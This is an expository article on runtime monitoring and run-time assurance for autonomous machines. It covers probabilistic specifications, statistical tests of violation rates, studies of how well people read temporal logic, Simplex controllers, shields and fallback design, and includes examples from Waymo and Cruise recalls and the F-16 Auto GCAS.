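"There is a 1% chance that the pedestrian will step out" may mean that 1 in 100 pedestrians in this position steps out. It may also express uncertainty about what is there, if the camera image doesn't show clearly whether the shape on the kerb is a person or a postbox. Giese, Bencomo and colleagues warn in *Living With Uncertainty in the Age of Runtime Models* that the effects of different sources of uncertainty tend to compound.

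A specification that gives only the hourly probability of a violation can cover fleets with quite different risks. Suppose one team knows that its cars break a rule at random, on average once in 10,000 hours. Another team thinks its software is equally likely to be perfect or to have a fault that causes an average of two violations in 10,000 hours. For both teams, the probability of a violation in the next hour is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 hours, the first team has a 63% chance of at least one violation and the second team 43%. More testing would help the second team find out which software it has, while the first team can reduce its risk only by changing the cars.

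Someone also has to choose the limit. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One requires the robot to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". The team turned this into a probability of at least 0.9, based on one expert's experience of laboratory experiments. The robot may therefore miss up to one potential collision in ten and still satisfy the rule. That might be acceptable for a slow, padded arm, but the person being dressed might choose a different number. As with the braking limits in traffic rules, choosing the number means deciding how much risk other people should bear, so it needs more than an engineer's experience.

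### What one run can and can't show

A single failure can prove that a system violates an absolute rule, but not a probabilistic one. For example, a rule might require that whenever the gap drops below 10 metres, the car restores it within 2 seconds with probability at least 99%. If the car fails once, this may be the one failure in a hundred that the rule allows. Even a car that meets the rule could fail ten times in a row, although at the permitted failure rate the probability is 1 in 100 billion billion. A monitor can therefore report only how strong the evidence of a violation is.

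The monitor has to count many cases to gather that evidence. A car that restores the gap with a probability of exactly 99% has about an 8% chance of failing at least three times in 100 cases, and about a 2% chance of failing at least four times. A monitor with a 5% limit on the risk of a false alarm would therefore raise an alarm at the fourth failure. Several cases can come from the same trip. *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work that splits one trace into several samples at chosen events, such as each moment when the gap becomes too short. But ten short gaps in the same traffic jam provide less evidence than ten on different days, because they have the same causes.

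Zhou, Yang and colleagues write rules without probabilities, for example that a drone completes its mission, and their monitor estimates the probability that the current flight will satisfy them. It learns a probabilistic model of the drone and its surroundings from past flights, combines the model with the rule, and calculates this probability for every state in advance. During a flight, it looks up the current state and warns the operator if the probability is below a threshold. They tested the method on a drone simulation platform. Such a monitor can warn during a single flight, but checking whether its probabilities are right still requires many flights.

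### How many hours are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars break a rule less than once in 10,000 hours. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of n hours without a violation would be 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. So after 30,000 hours without a violation, the company can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This means that a car with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular car has a 95% probability of being good enough.

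If violations occur, the company needs more hours to support the same claim:

| Violations observed | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Even a car with half the permitted violation rate has only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 30,000 hours without a violation. A large robotaxi fleet can drive that many hours in days, but a team flying three drones for two hours a day each would need almost 14 years.

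These calculations assume that conditions stay the same and that violations are independent. A software update may change the violation rate, so hours driven with the old version may no longer count. A total in hours can also include very few instances of the dangerous situation. To show that a car handles at least 99% of flooded roads correctly, engineers need to record it handling about 300 of them without a failure, regardless of how many hours it has driven on dry roads.

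### Watching the rate across a fleet

A company that wants to notice when its cars get worse has to keep checking, but if it repeats an ordinary 5% test every day, the risk of at least one false alarm keeps growing. Sequential tests account for repeated checking. In the best-known one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the monitor keeps a running score that compares two possible rates.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 violation in 10,000 hours, and the company wants an alarm if the rate is five times as high. The monitor starts at zero and does the following:

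1. For every 1,000 hours of driving, it subtracts 0.4.
2. For every violation, it adds 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5.
3. At +2.94 it raises an alarm, and at −2.94 it gives the all-clear. Either way, it then starts again from zero.

Each test has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm at the acceptable rate and a 5% chance of a wrong all-clear at the high rate. Two violations within the first 680 hours trigger an alarm, while about 7,400 hours without a violation lead to an all-clear. The 7,400 hours are far less than 30,000 because the all-clear is only evidence against a rate five times the limit. The true rate could still be twice the limit.

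To compute the score, the monitor must record both violations and driving hours. For a rule about a particular situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus, it should count encounters instead of hours.

### Assumptions plus duties

Engineers can make an absolute rule realistic by stating its assumptions. As in RSS, the specification then combines an assumption about the surroundings (the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than, say, 8 m/s²) with a requirement for the machine (the car must never hit that vehicle). The randomness then lies in whether the assumption holds.

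The simplest way to write this down has a serious weakness. "If the assumption holds, then the machine does its duty" is true whenever the assumption is false. A monitor that evaluates only this formula would report success in situations its designers never planned for:

| Assumption | Duty | Verdict of the simple formula | More useful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | done | satisfied | satisfied |
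| holds | broken | violated | violated |
| fails | done | satisfied | assumption failed |
| fails | broken | satisfied | assumption failed, and duty broken |

The monitor needs to check the specification's assumptions about the environment separately and report when they fail. Otherwise, it could display "satisfied" for a car on a flooded road because the specification assumed a dry one.

A specification can also miss a violation because an assumption about the environment fails later. Suppose the specification is "if the assumption always holds, then the duty always holds". A car fails in its duty to keep a safe gap at 10:00, and at 10:05 the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the specification assumed. The formula is satisfied because the assumption did not always hold. An online monitor could never report a violation of this formula, since the assumption might still fail later. If the specification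 instead requires the duty at every moment until the assumption first fails, the monitor can report the 10:00 violation immediately.

Some assumptions about the environment are statements about probability, such as "at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians steps out without looking". No single trip can confirm or refute such an assumption, so the company has to monitor it across the fleet, using the same statistical methods it would use to check a probabilistic requirement on the vehicle.

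### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved the assumption that the lane ahead is fit to drive on, which is the kind of assumption engineers easily leave unwritten. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Nobody was hurt.

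A better sensor might not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the danger. It lacked an adequate duty for the case in which the road was possibly impassable. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle but not to a flood, and the car couldn't be sure which it was facing. A suitable rule would need a probability:

*always (the probability that the water ahead is too deep exceeds p → stop before reaching it)*

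Someone would have to choose p. If it is too low, cars will stop in the road at every large puddle, and if it is too high, a car will occasionally drive into a creek.

Waymo's immediate remedy avoided this choice. On the same day, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads from its cars' "approved scope of operation". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On 11 May, NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still listed the final remedy as under development.

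Waymo effectively narrowed the operational design domain, and a monitor can check such a restriction before a car meets water. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. "No flash flood warning is in effect here" is a much simpler condition than "the water ahead is shallow", but requiring it also keeps cars off many dry roads.

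The other recall concerned construction zones on freeways. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

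Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The two problems may have occurred together. Checking the assumption "this lane is open" would help with the recognition failures only if the monitor had its own source of information, such as a list of planned closures. The priority problem resembles the conflict between rules at stopped school buses, and a monitor with a correct rule about construction zones could have detected it.

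In mid-June, NHTSA's letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) described the freeway restriction as an interim measure. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

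It is also risky to treat violations as independent, since five events happened on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so 30,000 hours without a violation may only show that the fleet didn't meet a closure of that kind.

### Can people tell what a formula allows?

Someone has to check that a specification with assumptions, probabilities and nested time limits expresses what its writers meant. Researchers often claim that people can do this because formal rules are readable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested them on people other than its own authors.

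In one experiment, 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw a map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a signal temporal logic (STL) specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" and "invalid because it allows blue to lose". Each person judged 30 cases, and the specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

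On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They usually recognised valid specifications, but mostly gave wrong answers when a specification allowed blue to lose. For a safety monitor, approving an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the approved rule permits an accident.

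Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred that version. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues don't claim that engineers would do equally badly at work. The task was new to everyone, and professionals have more time and better tools, but the specifications were also simpler than most real ones.

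A follow-up experiment tested whether people do better if they work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people ten specifications each and asked whether they were valid or invalid. One group just answered. Two other groups also had to support each answer by drawing routes on the map. A "valid" answer required three winning routes that satisfied the specification, and an "invalid" answer required one losing route that satisfied it. For one of these two groups, a runtime monitor also checked whether their route satisfied the specification.

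Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This score is hard to compare with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers is right half the time. Examples may still help, because participants had to think of the revealing route themselves and couldn't draw a way to lose that they had overlooked.

Writing formulas is harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, to find out which ones caused trouble. They then tested three more groups, whose error rates were:

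| Group | Errors in translating LTL into English | Errors in translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing specifications was leaving out "always". This is easy to do because the English sentence "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes" clearly applies at all times, whereas the LTL formula "obstacle → braking" applies only to the first step. If there is no obstacle when the car sets off, the monitor reports "satisfied" and does not check any later steps.

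Many people also misread "until". Half of the 57 students thought that "p until q" could hold even if q never happens. Under the rule *(gap > 5) until (gap > 12)*, they would expect a car that keeps an 8-metre gap forever to comply, although the rule requires the gap to exceed 12 metres at some point.

Beginners seem to typically write specifications that are too permissive. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analysed how novices write software models and found that they wrote 37% of properties correctly in a simpler logic without time, and fewer in temporal logic, where their properties were often too permissive. A monitor with such a rule doesn't raise an alarm when it should, so its users may not notice the mistake for a long time.

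### What structured English adds

Training can reduce some of these errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor based on the misconceptions found in the earlier study. Tools can also show writers what their formulas mean. *STL Debugger*, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates example signals, so an engineer who sees an unwanted one can revise the formula. Its developers used it to formalise driving scenarios from an international standard and found it useful even though they were trained in logic.

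FRET takes over more of the writing. The engineer fills in separate fields, such as the condition, the component, the probability, the timing and the response, and the software generates the formula. The dressing robot has this requirement:

*Upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall immediately satisfy "motion stopped".*

FRET gives each word a fixed meaning. "Upon" triggers a requirement when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies it at every moment the condition is true. FRET also inserts the "always" that writers might otherwise leave out. But writers still have to know the conventions. If they leave the timing field empty, FRET uses "eventually", and no finite run can violate a requirement to stop the robot eventually. "Immediately" means in the same time step, so whether a moving arm can stop that quickly depends on the length of the step.

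The translation software also needs checking. Mavridou and colleagues tested theirs by generating small random models, working out the correct answer for each by a separate method, and comparing it with the formula's answer. They found that an early version of the formula for rules that apply only during a certain mode of operation required nothing if the mode never ended. The faulty formula looked so similar to the correct one that a reader could easily have missed the difference.

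For the dressing robot, the fields helped mainly by forcing people to answer questions about the requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues turned the 146 requirements into 117 distinct formal ones, because some requirements from separate hazards demanded the same behaviour, while others contained several duties. Over ten weeks, they spent about ten hours with the expert clarifying wording. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. The tool showed that a number was missing, but it couldn't provide one. The finished rules also still need testing for logical mistakes, like those that SpecVerifier found in drone monitors.

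### Learning the rules from examples

If people find formulas hard to write, software might learn them from recorded runs. Engineers usually label each run as desired or undesired, and the software searches for an STL formula with positive robustness on the desired runs and negative robustness on the others. For example, it might learn *always[0,3] (gap > 8.2)* from recordings of cars following each other. Engineers can read and check this formula more easily than a neural network, though the reading experiments suggest that they shouldn't rely too much on such checks.

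A learned formula will misjudge some new runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, use conformal prediction to show when its judgement is reliable. Instead of a single label, the method returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works as follows:

1. Take some labelled runs that the formula classifies correctly, and find the one whose robustness is closest to zero. Its distance from zero is the margin, for example 1 metre.
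2. Give every other calibration run a score of 0 if its robustness is on the correct side of zero and outside the margin, 1 if it is inside the margin, and a very large number if it is on the wrong side and outside the margin.
3. Pick the score that gives the desired coverage, as for forecasts (the 95th smallest of 99 for 95%).
4. For a new run, calculate the score that each label would have, and keep the labels whose score is no higher than the chosen one.

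Suppose the chosen score is 1. A new run with a robustness of 2 metres gets only the label "desired", because "undesired" would have a very large score. A run with a robustness of 0.4 metres is inside the margin, so it gets both labels and the result is ambiguous. Li and colleagues also include an approximate version of this procedure in the training. On standard test data, this gave fewer ambiguous results and fewer classification errors than the methods they compared it with.

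As with forecasts, a distribution shift can invalidate the guarantee. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a formula from runs in normal conditions, refine it with a few runs from the conditions in which the machine will operate, and reweight the calibration runs. To find the weights, the software represents each run as a point and measures the distance to its neighbours in the training data and in the new data. If the training neighbours are twice as far away as the new ones, and each point has two coordinates, the run gets a weight of 2², or 4, before scaling. In their experiments, the reweighted method produced sets that missed the correct label for a smaller share of runs.

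But Wang and colleagues assume that the same run would get the same label in both conditions. Following another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 metres is comfortable on a dry road but dangerous on ice. If the trace contains only speed and distance, the two runs look identical but need different labels, and reweighting can't fix that. The trace would also have to include the road's grip.

#### Common behaviour may not be acceptable

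A more basic objection is that recordings show what people do, which isn't always what they should do. A formula learned from the congested Chinese highways, where most drivers kept less than the legal distance, would accept much shorter gaps than the law does. Some methods learn from positive examples alone, so if every recorded run counts as positive, the most dangerous one that didn't end in a crash can set the limit. A 95% guarantee doesn't help, because it concerns how well the formula reproduces the labels, including any that mark tailgating as normal.

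One proposal is to have people label runs by whether they are acceptable rather than common. This helps, and it requires no knowledge of logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses users who know what behaviour they want but can't write it in temporal logic. Earlier methods asked the user whether a proposed formula was correct and, if not, to supply a counterexample, which requires expertise. Judging a well-chosen run is easier. For example, to find out whether the gap must exceed 10 metres always or only on average, the software can show a run in which the gap briefly drops to 9 metres and ask whether this is acceptable. The answer eliminates one of the rules. However, the user may judge the run by its harmless ending and overlook that the same behaviour could have caused a crash.

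Another option is to use data only to set the numbers in a specification, as the insulin monitor's developers did with each patient's thresholds. They labeled the data by what happened to the simulated patient, not by what controllers normally do. This seems the stronger approach where a trustworthy simulator exists, although the simulator's errors will affect the thresholds.

The objection also applies much less to assumptions than to duties. Recordings are the right evidence for how hard other drivers brake and how often pedestrians step out without looking, because these are facts about behaviour. Data can show that 1 driver in 1,000 brakes harder than 8 m/s², but people still have to decide whether a car should keep enough distance for that driver.

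## What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something responds to it. A pilot or driver can respond, but a driverless car may have nobody on board and less than a second to react. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what the car will do, which software will do it, and when normal operation will resume.

### The Simplex architecture

One widely used design is the Simplex architecture, which got its name in the 1990s. It has four parts:

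1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. It performs well but is too complex to verify.
2. A trusted controller is simple enough to verify. It keeps the machine safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily.
3. A monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe after the untrusted controller's next command.
4. A switch passes on the untrusted command if the answer is yes, and otherwise gives control to the trusted controller.

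*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. A fast, unverified program rearranges a list, and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

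A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because its effects haven't happened yet. The Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the machine could recover from the command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

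### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle that its untrusted controller hasn't recognised. The trusted controller can only brake, at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks one command every 0.1 seconds:

| Distance now | Distance after the next command | Needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 28 m | 25 m | allow |
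| 28 m | 26 m | 25 m | allow |
| 26 m | 24 m | 25 m | switch |

The trusted controller brakes from 26 metres and stops the car 1 metre short of the obstacle. If the switch came one step later, at 24 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the machine safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one time step. Delays require extra margin. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels 6 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 31 metres to stop instead of 25.

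An experiment with a delivery robot shows how much such details matter. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, required the robot to stay within 1 metre of its path and deliberately injected faults into the untrusted controller. The monitor predicted where the robot would be after one or more steps of 0.05 seconds and checked whether a trusted controller could recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the physical robot, the largest deviations were:

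| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, depending on the controllers and the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. Jäger and colleagues chose the longer look-ahead by trial, so experiments support it but the proof doesn't cover it. They then let a neural network drive the robot on an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the trusted controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second.

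Jäger and colleagues worked out the recoverable states in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each trusted controller. This may be impossible for more complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof, so even the backup controller can be a neural network. In such designs, the backup proposes an escape route and the monitor checks it. If no new route passes, the machine follows the last route that passed.

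### An aviation standard for run-time assurance

Simplex is one form of run-time assurance. ASTM's aviation standard for it, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is intended mainly for drones with functions that developers can't certify in the traditional way, such as machine learning. The standard adds an input manager to the monitor, the switch and the trusted "recovery function". The input manager checks the data before the monitor and the recovery function use them.

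The standard requires two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the threshold at which the monitor triggers a recovery. In the car example, the obstacle is the outer boundary and the inner one is a little over 25 metres from it. The recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control, or it may keep the aircraft between the two boundaries for the rest of the flight, which is still safe under the standard.

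Designers may use the system only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. Suppose a drone's monitor detects a fence crossing in any wind, but its parachute brings it down inside the buffer only in winds of up to 10 m/s. The operator may then fly the drone only in winds of up to 10 m/s.

The trusted parts must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*). The burden of proof therefore moves to simpler components. A company can also update the untrusted function with fewer changes to the certification. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function. It tells them to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but doesn't give a number.

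### Changing one action instead of the whole controller

A shield lets the untrusted controller keep running and replaces only its unsafe actions. If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "straight on", the shield can remove the unsafe ones. For continuous commands, engineers often use a filter that picks the safe command closest to the one requested.

Take the same car at 20 m/s, and define its margin as the distance to the obstacle minus the 25 metres it needs to stop. One possible filter lets the margin shrink each second by no more than its present size. If the untrusted controller keeps requesting a constant speed, the two designs respond as follows:

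| Distance | Margin | Filter | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | no change | no change |
| 40 m | 15 m | brake at 2 m/s² | no change |
| 35 m | 10 m | brake at 4 m/s² | no change |
| 30 m | 5 m | brake at 6 m/s² | no change |
| 25 m | 0 m | brake at 8 m/s² | brake at 8 m/s² |

Each row assumes that the car is still travelling at 20 m/s, although a car with this filter would have slowed down earlier. The filter intervenes more gently because it starts sooner, but this means it also intervenes in some situations the untrusted controller would have handled by itself.

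A shield needs a model of how each action changes the machine's state, but it doesn't need to know how the untrusted controller works. The diabetes shield, for example, had to forecast every patient's glucose. A shield also needs at least one safe action at every step, as the pacemaker enforcer does. Jäger and colleagues warn that a filter which solves an optimisation problem in every control cycle may find no solution when its constraints conflict, or may not finish in time.

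A third design mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the trusted controller more weight as danger approaches. This avoids a sudden switch, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into it.

### Fallbacks for cars, drones and pumps

A trusted controller needs a safe state to aim for. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that cars and aircraft that land vertically can come to rest, while fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving but can fly in a safe circle. They can circle only until their fuel runs out. An insulin pump has no resting state, since both giving and withholding insulin change the patient's glucose for hours.

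| Machine | Fallback | What it requires | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop in the lane | Brakes | Other traffic hits it |
| Car | Pull over | Brakes, steering and perception | It hits someone on the way |
| Drone | Land immediately | Flight control and clear ground | It lands on people or a road |
| Drone | Fly home | Position data and enough battery | It runs out of power or gets lost |
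| Drone | End the flight | A parachute or engine cut-off | Wind carries it beyond the buffer |
| Pump | Stop insulin | A working pump | High glucose later |

The more useful fallbacks tend to depend on more equipment, so flying home may be the worst choice if the alarm concerns a GPS fault. ASTM therefore requires a priority scheme when a system has several recovery functions, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk.

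An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows that a sensible fallback can cause harm. A human driver's car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane.

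For an insulin pump, how long an intervention lasts matters as much as when it starts. Stopping insulin for a few minutes after a false alarm does little harm, but a long interruption can be dangerous. A designer could limit how long the interruption lasts, or return to the patient's usual background dose once the danger of low glucose has passed.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

The answer depends on the fallback. Let F be the harm of an unnecessary intervention and M the harm that a necessary one prevents. Intervening is worthwhile if the probability of real danger exceeds

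*F / (F + M).*

If a crash counts as 1,000 and needless gentle braking as 1, the threshold is about 0.1%. If needlessly opening a parachute counts as 100, the threshold is about 9%. The earlier example, in which 2% of alarms were correct, falls between them. One monitor can therefore trigger a mild response at a low probability and a drastic response only at a higher one. For an insulin pump, F and M are closer together because both errors can harm the same patient.

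False alarms also do indirect harm if they lead people to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues describe the development of Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter jet when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The requirements were therefore, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. For example, the system must not activate during landing.

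To find the right moment for a recovery to start, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. An intervention has to start early enough to work, but late enough that a competent pilot would already have acted. On a slow machine with long delays, there may be no moment that meets both conditions.

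### When control flickers

Suppose a monitor switches a car to the trusted controller whenever the car's margin falls below zero, and back to the untrusted controller as soon as the margin is positive. The trusted controller brakes, the margin recovers, the untrusted controller accelerates, and the margin falls below zero again. At ten decisions a second, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second, which would wear out the actuators and jolt the passengers.

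The simplest way to reduce rapid switching between controllers is to use two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. For example, the trusted controller could take over at a margin of 1 metre and keep control until the margin reaches 5 metres. Designers can also make it hold control for a minimum time or until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Some systems wait for a person to reset them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the machine to be safe and stable before the untrusted controller resumes. A longer hold reduces switching but leaves the less capable controller in charge for longer.

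Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters to avoid flicker because their output changes smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues list flicker as a weakness of filters. Both can be right, since a smooth formula still produces jerky commands if noisy readings near the boundary keep turning a constraint on and off.

### Interventions that create new hazards

In Jäger and colleagues' tests, switching from one trusted controller to another was risky. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the robot stayed within its limit in all 86 interventions that used only one of the two trusted controllers. When the system could also switch between them to speed up the recovery, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, each time when the system switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. Such switches were safe in theory, but the theory relied on the same simplified equations of motion.

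The simulated insulin monitors also created hazards by correcting doses unnecessarily. Evaluations should therefore report how many hazards a safeguard causes as well as how many it prevents.

Safeguards on the same machine can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If it climbs to avoid the ground first, it may cross the geofence. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would be harder to build. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) similarly argues that giving every component its own Simplex system doesn't make the whole machine safe, because the components affect one another.

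### Why monitors should be independent, and what it costs

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 failure in 100. If the two errors are independent, an undetected failure occurs once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the controller's failures come from a camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of these, undetected failures occur about once in 92,000 hours, or eleven times as often. Improving the monitor's software would barely help, because the shared camera causes most of the undetected failures.

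*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) points out that one crash can also disable every part of many Simplex designs, because the parts all run on the same processor and operating system. One solution is to put the monitor and the trusted controller on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012) also uses this separation to protect a machine against malware in its untrusted controller.

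Running a second copy of the same software doesn't help against design faults, because both copies contain them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor, which have fewer weaknesses in common. Shared assumptions are harder to notice. If the controller and the monitor both assume that the car can brake at 8 m/s², both will be wrong on ice, even if they use separate sensors and chips. Both can also be misled by wrong information from a person, such as the remote assistant's answer about the school bus.

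Full independence would require a second set of sensors, processors and power supplies, and a second team that makes its own assumptions. On a small drone, the extra weight shortens every flight. Independent sensors will also sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, causing false alarms. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore lets the learned and trusted parts cooperate in perceiving the surroundings. This may avoid needless fallbacks, but errors can also spread through each connection. It seems sensible to guard first against failures that would disable both parts, such as a blinded camera or a crashed computer.

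### Advice instead of override

A monitor can also recommend actions and leave the decision to someone else. In *Runtime Consultants*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) propose software that recommends the next action at every step, based on everything that has happened so far. They don't assume that anyone will follow the recommendations. Suppose a drone has to reach a landing site without entering a restricted area. The software might recommend "left" or "straight on". If the pilot turns right instead, it recommends the best action from the new position, much as a car's navigation system recalculates a route.

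This approach can handle goals that shields generally can't, such as "eventually reach the landing site". A shield can block a move into the restricted area, but no single action breaks the landing-site rule, so a shield can't enforce it. A consultant can also rank safe actions, for example by fuel use. Fisman and Sudit prove that for most of the goals they studied, each recommendation takes constant time, however long the run has been. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether surgeons or pilots would follow the advice or benefit from it.

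Advice also works only if someone can act on it. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times to order the student to recover, but the student didn't respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.
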